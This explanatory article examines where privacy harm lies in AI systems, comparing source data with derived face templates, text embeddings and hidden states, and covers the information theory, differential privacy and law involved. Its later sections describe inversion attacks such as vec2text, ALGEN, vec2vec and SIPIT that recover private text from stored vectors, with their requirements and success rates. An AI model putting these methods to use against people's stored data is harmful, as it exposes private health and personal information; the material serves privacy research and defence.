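# Where harm lies in AI systems: derived representations or source data

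## Source data, derived representations and where harm can lie

AI systems start from source data, which is the material someone collected before any model processed it, such as photographs, messages, browsing records and training documents. The systems compute other things from this data, and their owners often keep the results. Anything computed from source data and then kept or used in its place is called a derived representation. Examples include the list of numbers a photo service keeps for each face in its albums and the language model a developer keeps after training it on billions of pages.

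Lawmakers and engineers can try to prevent harm at several points along this path, by restricting what a company collects, what it computes and keeps, or what it does with either. The choice matters because deleting one of these objects does not delete the others. For example, a company can delete a photograph and keep the numbers computed from it, or the reverse.

### One photograph

Suppose Anna runs a race for a diabetes charity, and a friend uploads a picture of her at the finish line to a photo-storage service. The picture is a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Software finds her face, crops the picture to it and feeds the crop to a neural network. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google network of this kind. One version turns a crop of 220 by 220 pixels, or 145,200 numbers, into 128 numbers. Each of these fits into a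 single byte without loss of accuracy, so the output for a face takes up 128 bytes, slightly less than a full-length SMS.

The short list is an embedding: a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. If the service stores it in order to recognise Anna later, it is also a template. (Templates can hold other measurements too, and voices and fingerprints have them as well as faces.)

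Training, rather than a person, determined what the 128 numbers measure. The network processed pictures in threes, two of one person and one of somebody else. The training procedure adjusted the network until the embeddings of the two pictures of the same person were closer together, by a set margin, than those of a pair showing different people. Schroff and colleagues did this with between 100 and 200 million face crops from about eight million people. The resulting numbers are useful for comparison, but no individual number has a meaning that a person could read off, such as the distance between the eyes.

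A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. Multiply the lists together position by position, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). FaceNet scales every embedding to length 1, so the division drops out. With three numbers in place of 128, the sum is easy to do by hand:

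- Anna at the finish line: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Anna in an older album: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- A stranger: (0, 0.28, 0.96)

The two pictures of Anna score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Anna and the stranger score 0 + 0.8 × 0.28 + 0 = 0.22. Scores range from −1 to 1, and whoever runs the system picks a cut-off above which two faces count as the same person. Schroff and colleagues used squared distance, which for lists of length 1 equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The cut-off of 1.1 in one of their illustrations therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, which would match the two pictures of Anna but not Anna and the stranger.

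Someone tagged the older picture with Anna's name, so the new one now has her name too. According to the plaintiffs in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw's text), the gallery app on Samsung phones does the grouping step on the device. Another photo service might go further and add a line to Anna's user profile, its stored record of her traits, interests and history. The line might give the date and place of the race and list "running" as an interest. It might also list "diabetes" as a possible health condition because of the charity's logo on her shirt.

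### After deletion

If the friend deletes the picture and the service erases it, the template remains unless someone deletes that too, and it will match the next photograph of Anna that anyone uploads. The profile still lists the race and the possible diabetes. If the company used the picture to train its recognition network, the picture also slightly influenced the network's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. The FaceNet version described above has 140 million weights.

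Regulators already treat source data and derived representations as separate things to delete. In 2021 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a settlement requiring the photo-app company Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the face embeddings of people who had not consented, and any recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The agency alleged that Everalbum had also kept the photographs, so this was not a case of embeddings remaining after the photographs were deleted. But an order to delete only the photographs would have left the company with working face recognition.

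A company can also delete derived data while keeping the source. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced that Meta would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The announcement did not cover the photographs on Facebook, and Meta intended to keep DeepFace, its recognition software, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). A company that has both the photographs and the software can recreate the templates quickly. The smallest FaceNet network needed 30 milliseconds per image on a mobile phone in 2015. Reconstructing a photograph from a template is much harder and requires a deliberate attack that may only partly succeed.

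A template also depends on the network that made it. Two networks trained separately will generally produce unrelated lists of numbers for the same face, and Schroff and colleagues had to train a new network specially to make its embeddings comparable with an older one's. A thief who copies Anna's template therefore gains most if he can also run the network that made it.

### Activations, probes and how to read an AUC

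Weights stay fixed after training, and the same weights process everybody's pictures. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes one input, so Anna's picture produces a different set from the stranger's. The first layer of the FaceNet version above turns 145,200 pixel values into 774,400 activations, and later layers reduce these to the final 128. An embedding is in effect a saved set of activations.

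Researchers often test what information activations hold by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. To detect eyeglasses, for example, a researcher would record the activations for many faces with and without glasses, then fit a weighted sum that is high for faces with glasses and low for faces without them. If the probe also works on new faces, the activations carry information about glasses. The model may not use that information, though, so researchers often dispute what probes prove.

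The usual score for a probe, or any other detector, is the AUC (also written AUROC). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. For example, suppose a detector for glasses gives three faces with glasses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two faces without glasses scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one face with glasses and one without. The face with glasses scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

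An AUC averages over everyone, so it can be low even when a few people are at high risk. For example, an attacker might try to work out which of 200 patients were among the 100 whose records trained a model. The attacker's detector gives five of those 100 a high score that nobody else receives, and scores the other 195 patients at random. Its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely better than guessing, even though it identifies five of the training patients with certainty.

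For this reason, it also helps to know how many true cases the detector catches when it may raise very few false alarms. Schroff and colleagues reported that the network described above recognised 87.9% of pairs showing the same person when the cut-off let one in a thousand pairs of different people pass as a match. At that setting, a search comparing Anna's face with a million strangers would match about a thousand of them. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but false matches still add up in a large search, so some of the names these systems attach to faces will be wrong.

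### Disclosure, inference and capability

Derived objects can do harm in quite different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

Some derived representations disclose their source data. Inversion means reconstructing that data, wholly or partly, from the representation. It works on text as well as on faces. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered many short sentences word for word from the embeddings that commercial services compute. Membership inference means working out from a model or a published statistic whether a given record was in the data behind it. This discloses less than inversion, but sometimes enough to cause harm. If a diabetes clinic trains a model on its patients' eye scans, someone who establishes that Anna's scan was among them learns that she was a patient there, without seeing the scan.

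The harm in Anna's profile comes from inference. An inferred trait is a characteristic, such as "diabetes", that a system assigns to a person who did not supply it. The diabetes label discloses nothing that was in the photograph, which showed a woman in a charity shirt. If the guess is right, the company now knows something that Anna may have told nobody. If it is wrong, an insurer who buys the profile may still act on it. Face matching is also a form of inference, since it assigns a name to somebody who may not have given one. Adding noise to a template so that nobody can rebuild the picture would do little to protect Anna if the noisy template still matched her.

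Harm can also lie in capability, meaning what the object can produce. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that specialises a large model without altering the original; the best-known type is LoRA. Someone could collect ordinary holiday pictures of Anna, train an adapter on them, and use it with an image generator to make fake sexual images of her. Each source picture is harmless, but the adapter would be dangerous even if nobody could extract any of them from it. Weights can also be harmful in this way when the training data contains no particular victim, as when a model has learned to give competent help with a weapon.

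### Where a control can act

Controls on source data act earliest. If the service had never received the finish-line picture, nobody could have computed anything from it. A rule on collection covers everything later derived from the data, including kinds of representation that engineers have not yet invented, and it does not require a regulator to understand embeddings. It is weaker when someone else supplies a person's data, as when Anna's friend uploaded the picture. Clearview AI, a US company, goes further by gathering faces from the public internet, converting them to vectors and letting its clients search them, as described in 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. People whose pictures are already in such a database need protections other than a limit on future collection.

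Controls on derived representations cover what remains after the source data is deleted. Even with the photograph gone, the service can recognise Anna until it deletes the template, and it keeps the diabetes guess until it deletes the profile entry. These controls also apply when a company deletes its users' messages and keeps only the embeddings in order to hold less data. Elaasar and Lopes warn that such a company may be retaining recoverable text without realising it.

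The argument for controlling how templates are used is that the harm depends on the use. The same template, with the same 128 numbers, can unlock Anna's phone or give her name to a stranger on a train. In *Data Is What Data Does*, the legal scholar Solove (2024) argues on similar grounds that privacy law should focus on harm and risk instead of the nature of the data. A rule on use can allow Anna to unlock her phone while forbidding the stranger from identifying her, whereas a ban on templates would prevent both. But a thief with a copy of the database will ignore the rule, and enforcing it depends on somebody noticing the forbidden use.

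The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of two laws that come up repeatedly in this debate, is the European Union's main law on personal data. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It requires organisations to have a lawful basis for processing such data, to hold only what their stated purposes require, and to respond to people's requests for access, correction or erasure.

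The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, bars private companies from collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry, without written notice and written consent. Companies must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and people can sue for $1,000 or more per violation.

Both laws apply at more than one stage. The GDPR restricts collection through data minimisation and use through purpose limitation, which generally stops an organisation from reusing data in ways incompatible with its original reason for collecting them. BIPA requires organisations to get consent before collecting data and to destroy them eventually. How far the GDPR reaches derived objects depends largely on its definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed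 in October 2026 to keep that definition as they entered negotiations over amending the law.

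## How much of the source a representation keeps

A theorem from information theory seems to favour controls on source data. Let X be the source, such as Anna's photograph. Let R be a representation that a system computes from X, such as her template, and let S be a secret, such as whether she has diabetes. By the data-processing inequality, R cannot carry more information about S than X does:

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;X)

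Here I(S;X) is the mutual information between S and X, the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces an observer's uncertainty about S. If S is a yes-or-no secret with even odds, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is then one bit if X always reveals S, and zero if X has no connection with S.

The proof calculates the information that X and R together carry about S in two ways. The first total is what X carries plus whatever R adds once X is known, which is zero because R came from X. The second is what R carries plus whatever X adds once R is known, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so R carries at most as much information about S as X does.

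If a photograph contains no clue to Anna's health, no software can extract one from it. Deleting the template while keeping the photograph removes no information, because the photograph still contains all of it. Both points hold only if the source includes everything that went into the representation. A profile that combines photographs, purchases and locations can reveal more than any one of them, so a regulator who judged each source separately could underestimate what the profile reveals.

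### What a real observer can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for observers with limits. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer can run. Each method gives a probability to every possible answer, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. Write H_V(S|X) for the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves after seeing X, and H_V(S) for the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is the difference:

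I_V(X→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals the mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase it.

A one-bit cipher shows this. The secret S and the key K are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The ciphertext C is 0 if S and K are equal and 1 if they differ. The observer receives both K and C, so X is the pair (K, C).

| S | K | C |
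|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair determines S, which is 1 exactly when K and C differ, so the mutual information is one bit. Suppose the observer can only take a weighted sum of K and C and turn it into a probability, as a simple probe does. K is 1 equally often for both values of S, and so is C. No choice of weights beats answering "50%" every time, so the penalty stays at one bit and the usable information is zero. If someone else decrypts the message and gives the same observer the result, the observer can read S directly and the usable information rises to one bit. The mutual information was one bit throughout, so the inequality still holds.

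Xu and colleagues use the same argument for RSA, a real cipher, and for the features that neural networks compute. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A face network similarly makes the information in a photograph easier to use. Comparing two pictures of Anna pixel by pixel fails if she has turned her head, but comparing their templates takes a few lines of arithmetic.

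This reply to the inequality is strongest when the processing is scarce or expensive. Anyone who can run a face-recognition network can use Anna's photograph almost as easily as her template, but someone who wants to search billions of photographs gains much more from a database of templates that another company has already computed.

Processing can also make information harder to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later theory of information for computationally limited observers, gives the example of a pseudorandom generator. Its output is determined by a short seed, but looks random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the seed. A derived object can therefore be more dangerous than its source or much safer, depending on the computation and who holds the result.

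### Spare capacity

By a rough estimate, an embedding could hold far more information than a short text contains. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), so a text of 32 tokens needs about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers with 32 bits each has 24,576 bits, about 51 times as many.

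The comparison goes the other way for Anna's face. Her template holds only 1,024 bits, while the crop it came from holds more than a million. Many possible pictures must share each template, so nobody can count on recovering every pixel. But the template still holds far more than the 33 bits needed to single out one person among eight billion.

Spare capacity makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it. An encoder that returned the same 768 numbers for every text would still output 24,576 bits, but no one could learn anything about the text from them. How much of a text someone can recover from its embedding depends on the encoder's training, which determines what the embedding keeps, and on the decoder.

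Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a vector can hold when it is optimized for that purpose. They froze a language model and adjusted one input vector per text until the model reproduced that text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B takes vectors of 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each could in theory hold 1,931 tokens. The model reproduced up to 512 tokens of ordinary prose and 316 of random words, where its knowledge of English was little help. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), found that the decoding model limits the capacity.

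Ordinary language models pack their vectors much less tightly. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to rebuild texts from the activations that existing models compute at the last token. From 16-token texts the decoders recovered between 35% and 40% of tokens, and from 512-token texts only 5% to 6%. In Badger's own smaller models, training to predict the next word left the vector barely more informative than in an untrained network. Training to reproduce the input made a large difference: one such model let the decoder recover 92% of 512 tokens. These figures are lower limits, since a cleverer attack might recover more. (Vec2text, an attack on sentence embeddings, works by repeatedly correcting its own guess.)

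### Hidden states that are unique to their text

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots. Such a model computes a list of activations, called a hidden state, at each token, and the state at the last token depends on the whole prompt. They proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, where "almost surely" means that the probability of an exception is zero.

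In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings with zero volume. They construct one setting in which the two states differ, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights fall in a zero-volume set with probability zero. This is still true when the sets for all pairs of prompts are combined, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. Training preserves the result because a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

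The theorem assumes random starting weights from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps and exact real numbers, so it does not cover rounding. It also fails if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore tested six real models and found no collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs.

They then recovered prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works from left to right:

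1. Take the hidden state at the first position, which depends only on the first token.
2. Try candidate tokens, using gradients to choose likely ones, until one reproduces that state.
3. Fix that token and repeat at the next position.

SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, on GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered every test prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits.

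These attacks need the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. Someone might obtain the states from a leaked cache, or from a service that splits the model between a phone and a server. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work, and Badger's decoders did badly in that case. The two results are compatible, because a hidden state can be unique to a text and still be hard to reverse. Uniqueness does help an attacker who has a list of possible messages, since they could run each one through the model and see which state matches.

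Later work has tested both the proof and the attack. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to every layer but stressed that it describes an idealised model that computes with exact numbers. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, he found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to eight bits, and a small number at four bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had rounded the weights instead, so the activations could still differ. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different method to attack GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with a longer search over more candidates. Most errors involved common function words. Their attacker could detect a failed recovery without seeing the original prompt by checking whether the recovered tokens reproduced the stolen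 states.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing or transmitting hidden states should have the same data-protection duties as one holding the prompts. The experiments support this well for a full set of states, at least when the attacker can get the model. They provide much less evidence about a company that keeps one vector per document.

### Traits the model was never asked to learn

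A representation can cause harm without revealing its whole source. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained small networks on simple tasks, then trained a second classifier to predict unrelated traits from the networks' activations. They called the effect overlearning.

One network learned to classify faces by gender. A second classifier used the activations of that network's last layer before the output to identify which of 500 people a picture showed. It was right 33.7% of the time, against 1.4% for always guessing the most common person. On another set of faces, a classifier predicted race from a gender network's activations with 62.2% accuracy, against 42.5% for guessing. The accuracy for race hardly fell when Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network on faces of a single race, so that it couldn't learn the differences between races from its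 training data.

The data-processing inequality allows a gender classifier to retain race and identity, since both were visible in the pictures, though an engineer might have expected the classifier to discard them. It is less certain whether training produced these features, because probes can also be accurate on untrained networks. Garg (2026) notes this in *How High Is 0.6?* and recommends comparing every probe with what the input alone reveals. How the trait got into the representation matters little to someone worried about a leak.

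Song and Shmatikov also tried to remove the traits during training, which they call censoring, with results that varied by task. One method cut the identification of people from 33.7% to 10.6% and lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point, though a further attack brought identification back up to 16.4%. On photographs of places, the same method reduced recognition of the specific scene almost to guessing while lowering accuracy by under two points. On a face-identification task, it reduced the network's accuracy from 77% to 30%. Song and Shmatikov concluded that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks and that regulators should concentrate on how people apply models. Their evidence supports this more strongly for some tasks than for others. Censoring is also limited because the engineer must list the traits in advance and have examples of them.

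### Differential privacy

Differential privacy requires no such list. It limits how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a release, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set of possible releases T,

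P[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ allows for rare failures and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise the definition would permit a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their whole record.

Suppose a survey asks Anna whether she has diabetes, and her phone reverses her answer with probability 1/4 before sending it. A "yes" is three times as likely if she has diabetes (3/4) as if she does not (1/4). So e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero. An insurer who had put her chance of diabetes at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would raise it to 25% (odds of 3 to 9) after seeing a "yes".

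The insurer cannot weaken the privacy guarantee by analyzing that answer. Under the post-processing property, if a release is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is anything computed from it without further access to the data. This is because any later conclusion corresponds to the set of releases that would lead to it, and the definition of differential privacy covers every such set. The property resembles the data-processing inequality, but it starts from a known limit on the release, and it holds regardless of an attacker's computing power or outside knowledge.

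Differential privacy is therefore a guarantee about derived objects. A clinic can train a model on patients' records while capping each record's influence on the weights and adding noise. The guarantee then covers the weights and every copy, adapter or output that others make from them without going back to the records. It limits how well anyone can tell whether Anna's record was in the training data. It does not protect the clinic's original records from theft, nor does it protect a new eye scan that someone later feeds to the model. Each further release from the same records weakens the overall guarantee, since in the simplest accounting the values of ε and δ add up.

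Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If a differentially private study finds that runners in charity shirts often have the disease named on the shirt, a company can apply that finding to Anna even if she took no part in the study. Nor can differential privacy protect a face template without defeating its purpose, which is to distinguish her from everyone else. With a small ε and δ, a template made from Anna's photograph would have to look much like one made from a stranger's, so a system could no longer use it to recognise her.

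## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Companies store text embeddings mainly so that software can search by meaning. Suppose Anna, who has diabetes, asks a clinic's chatbot whether she can run a half-marathon while taking insulin. An encoder (a model that computes embeddings) turns her question into a list of numbers, and a vector database finds the stored lists closest to it. The closest match can be a leaflet about exercise and blood sugar, even if it never mentions running. The chatbot then copies the leaflet into a language model's prompt and answers from it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The clinic may also keep the embedding of Anna's question so that the chatbot can find it again when she returns.

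Many firms store their embeddings in a database rented from a specialist company. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes firms that send only embeddings to such a service, which returns the position of the best match and never receives the text. Other firms delete the text after a while and keep the embeddings. Both practices rest on the assumption that an embedding keeps the gist of a text but not its wording, so nobody could recover the text from it.

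### Guessing and correcting

Morris and colleagues tested that assumption with an attack called vec2text. Their attacker has a stolen embedding and can run the encoder on any text, but cannot see the encoder's internals. The attacker can easily check a guess by embedding it and measuring its cosine similarity to the stolen vector. Finding the right guess is hard because there are far too many possible texts to try them all.

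Vec2text uses two language models trained on millions of texts and their embeddings. The first takes the stolen embedding and generates a rough guess at the text, which the attacker then embeds. The second takes the stolen embedding, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and generates a corrected text. The attacker embeds the corrected text and repeats the correction step for up to 50 rounds. The most thorough version keeps several candidate texts after each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

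One target was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had his name and country right but his birth date and town wrong, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess had the right year and profession, and its similarity was 0.99. The third differed from the target only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

For 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder, the first guess never matched the original exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share of exact matches to 40.6%, and keeping several candidate guesses raised it to 92%. Most of the improvement came from re-embedding the guesses. In a separate comparison, a version that did this recovered 52% of passages exactly, while one that edited its text without this feedback recovered 4.2%.

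With OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens, although most of the words in the longer reconstructions were right. Morris and colleagues also attacked the first 32 tokens of hospital notes in which invented names replaced the patients' real ones. The attack recovered the full name in 89% of notes and the whole excerpt in 26%. It was weakest on specialist terms such as "hypoxic", and it sometimes garbled a name, turning "Arntson" into "Arpson".

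In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) used the original team's released attack models to recover 94% of the 32-token GTR passages. They also found that the attack's success depends on the length of the texts it was trained on. The released model for OpenAI's encoder, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly. (The 60.9% came from a separate model that the original team never published.) The 128-token model also recovered 36% of easy passwords from a real leak, such as "mafia4", and 4% of hard ones. The GTR model recovered none. Passwords have little meaning to encode, so some encoders evidently preserve spelling as well as meaning.

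### Commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a new pair of attack models for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages. They tested each on 800 texts of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly one sentence. The attack could make up to five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

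| Exact matches | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes selected the health-related texts from requests people had typed to chatbots, using keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". They warn against applying the 47.4% to medical records. Many of the requests start with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which may make them easier to reconstruct. Results were worst for code with all three encoders, perhaps because one wrong bracket prevents a match, but the test covered only snippets of a line or two.

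Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once, so small differences between encoders may be chance. They also had no control in which the attack models generated text without the embedding, so they could not measure how much of the attacks' success came from what the models had already learned about English. The missing control matters less for exact matches than for looser measures of similarity. A model that had learned only that people ask about symptoms would hardly ever generate the exact 70-character question, let alone do so for nearly half of 800 texts.

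The GTR figures are lower than the 92% reported in 2023, but the attack was much less thorough. In the earlier test, carrying several candidates more than doubled the exact matches. The new attack models were also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested on much shorter texts, a kind of mismatch that hurt vec2text in the reproduction. A more persistent attacker could probably do better, and Elaasar and Lopes present their rates as results for one configuration, not as an upper limit. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, and the trained attack can then be run on any number of stolen vectors from the same encoder.

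### What the attacker needs

Vec2text learns from millions of texts paired with their embeddings. These pairs are easy to get for a public encoder, since anyone can pay to embed their own texts. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million 70-token documents at $35. A firm with a private encoder is harder to attack this way because the attacker has to obtain the pairs from a leak.

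Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of pairs to about 1,000. Their attacker first trains a model to turn embeddings into text using public data and an encoder of their own. The attacker then takes the leaked texts, embeds them with that encoder, and looks for a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's. If vᵢ is the victim's embedding of text i and aᵢ is the attacker's, W minimises

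Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution that needs no training. Multiplying a stolen vector by W gives a vector that the attacker's own model can process.

Chen and colleagues scored the results with Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100. With 1,000 pairs, text reconstructed from OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings scored 41. Random vectors scored 7, and the attacker's own embeddings, which need no conversion, scored 54. A single pair gave a score of only about 10, which is weak support for the paper's claim that one pair is enough for a partly successful attack. The score for ada-002 fell to 19 when the target texts came from a different source than the attacker's training data.

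Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dispensed with both pairs and access to the victim's encoder. Their method, vec2vec, starts from a large collection of vectors from an unknown encoder and another from a familiar one, computed from different texts. It trains a translator between the two under three conditions:

- A second network, which learns to spot translated vectors, should fail to tell them from genuine ones.
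- A vector that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Texts that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

This can work because different encoders arrange meanings in similar ways, even though their individual numbers look unrelated. With a million vectors from the unknown encoder, one translator found the right match among 8,192 candidates 92% of the time. With 50,000 vectors it was right 81% of the time, and with 10,000 only 1%.

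Translated vectors revealed topics and fragments but not the exact text. Jha and colleagues ran an existing inversion method on the translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. For the best pair of encoders, a language model acting as judge found that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, such as a name or the subject of an expense report, which is a loose standard. The translators had also trained on the victim encoder's embeddings of Wikipedia-based text, whereas a thief with a clinic's database would have only vectors of clinical text to learn from. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a later comparison of reconstruction methods, still lists encoder access or leaked pairs as a requirement for every attack it covers. This does not contradict vec2vec if reconstruction means recovering wording.

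Two attacks from 2026 remove other obstacles. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses no leaked pairs and trains no text generator. An ordinary language model proposes candidates for the next word. The attacker sends some of the resulting phrases to the victim's encoder and uses the replies to steadily improve a conversion matrix, which ranks the other candidates. Each text takes about 2,180 queries. The reconstructions get the subject and some phrases right, but Kim and colleagues give no exact-match rate. Zero2Text easily beat vec2text in their tests, but they had limited vec2text to 1,000 training pairs. Someone who can query a public encoder thousands of times per text could usually collect far more pairs.

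*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that queries the encoder only in advance, to embed the two million texts its model trains on. A provider watching for suspicious queries would therefore see none during the attack itself. The model starts with a row of blanks and fills in every position at once, guided by the embedding, then revises the whole row over eight passes. On 32-token texts, it got 81.3% of tokens right for one encoder, or about six wrong tokens per text.

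| Test | What the attacker needs | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, Morris and colleagues | Millions of pairs, plus queries during the attack | 32 tokens; about 81 tokens | 92% exact (GTR-base); 8% exact (ada-002) |
| Vec2text, Elaasar and Lopes | Millions of pairs, plus queries during the attack | 60–80 characters | 10–47% exact (text-embedding-3-small) |
| ALGEN, Chen and colleagues | About 1,000 pairs | Short passages | Rouge-L of 41 (ada-002) |
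| Vec2vec, Jha and colleagues | Tens of thousands of vectors or more, no pairs or queries | Emails | Some information from up to 80% |
| Zero2Text, Kim and colleagues | About 2,180 queries per text, no leaked pairs | Up to 32 tokens | Rouge-L of 26 (text-embedding-3-small) |
| Masked diffusion, Xiao | Two million pairs, no queries during the attack | 32 tokens | 75–81% of tokens right |

Attackers can now recover text with less access, but less accurately. Attacks that recover whole sentences word for word still need many pairs of text and embedding from the encoder that produced the stored embeddings.

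### Noise and rounding

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each entry of the vector before storing it. When Morris and colleagues tried this on GTR-base with noise of a typical size of 0.01, search quality fell by about 2% on average, using a standard score for how well the first ten results are ranked. Vec2text's BLEU score, which measures overlapping phrases, fell to 13% of its value without noise.

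Noise disrupts Vec2text more than it disrupts search because recovering text requires much greater precision. In a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, a typical entry is about 0.036. Adding noise of 0.01 to every entry lowers the vector's cosine similarity to the original to about 0.96. But the noise points in a random direction, so it changes the comparison with any particular document by only about 0.01, which seldom alters the ranking. For Vec2text, even a similarity of 0.99 can be too low. The second guess about Nabo Gass had that similarity and still gave the wrong day and town.

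Noise protects less against an attacker who only wants the gist of the text. On the same encoder, noise of 0.01 lowered ALGEN's Rouge-L score only from 37 to 34. Noise of 0.05 lowered it to 22, but also hurt a classifier that used the embeddings to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 46.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Two noise mechanisms that satisfy a form of differential privacy appear to have worked against ALGEN in tests by Chen and colleagues, although they conclude that no defence they tried was effective. With this noise, ALGEN scored between 11 and 13, about what it scored on random vectors, and the classifier kept most of its accuracy at the mildest setting. Kim and colleagues tested the same mechanisms with much weaker noise and found that Zero2Text often still worked. At their strongest setting, its Rouge-L score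 fell from 26 to 14, compared with 10 for random noise. Neither team measured how the noise affects search, so it is unclear whether a working database could tolerate enough of it to stop both attacks.

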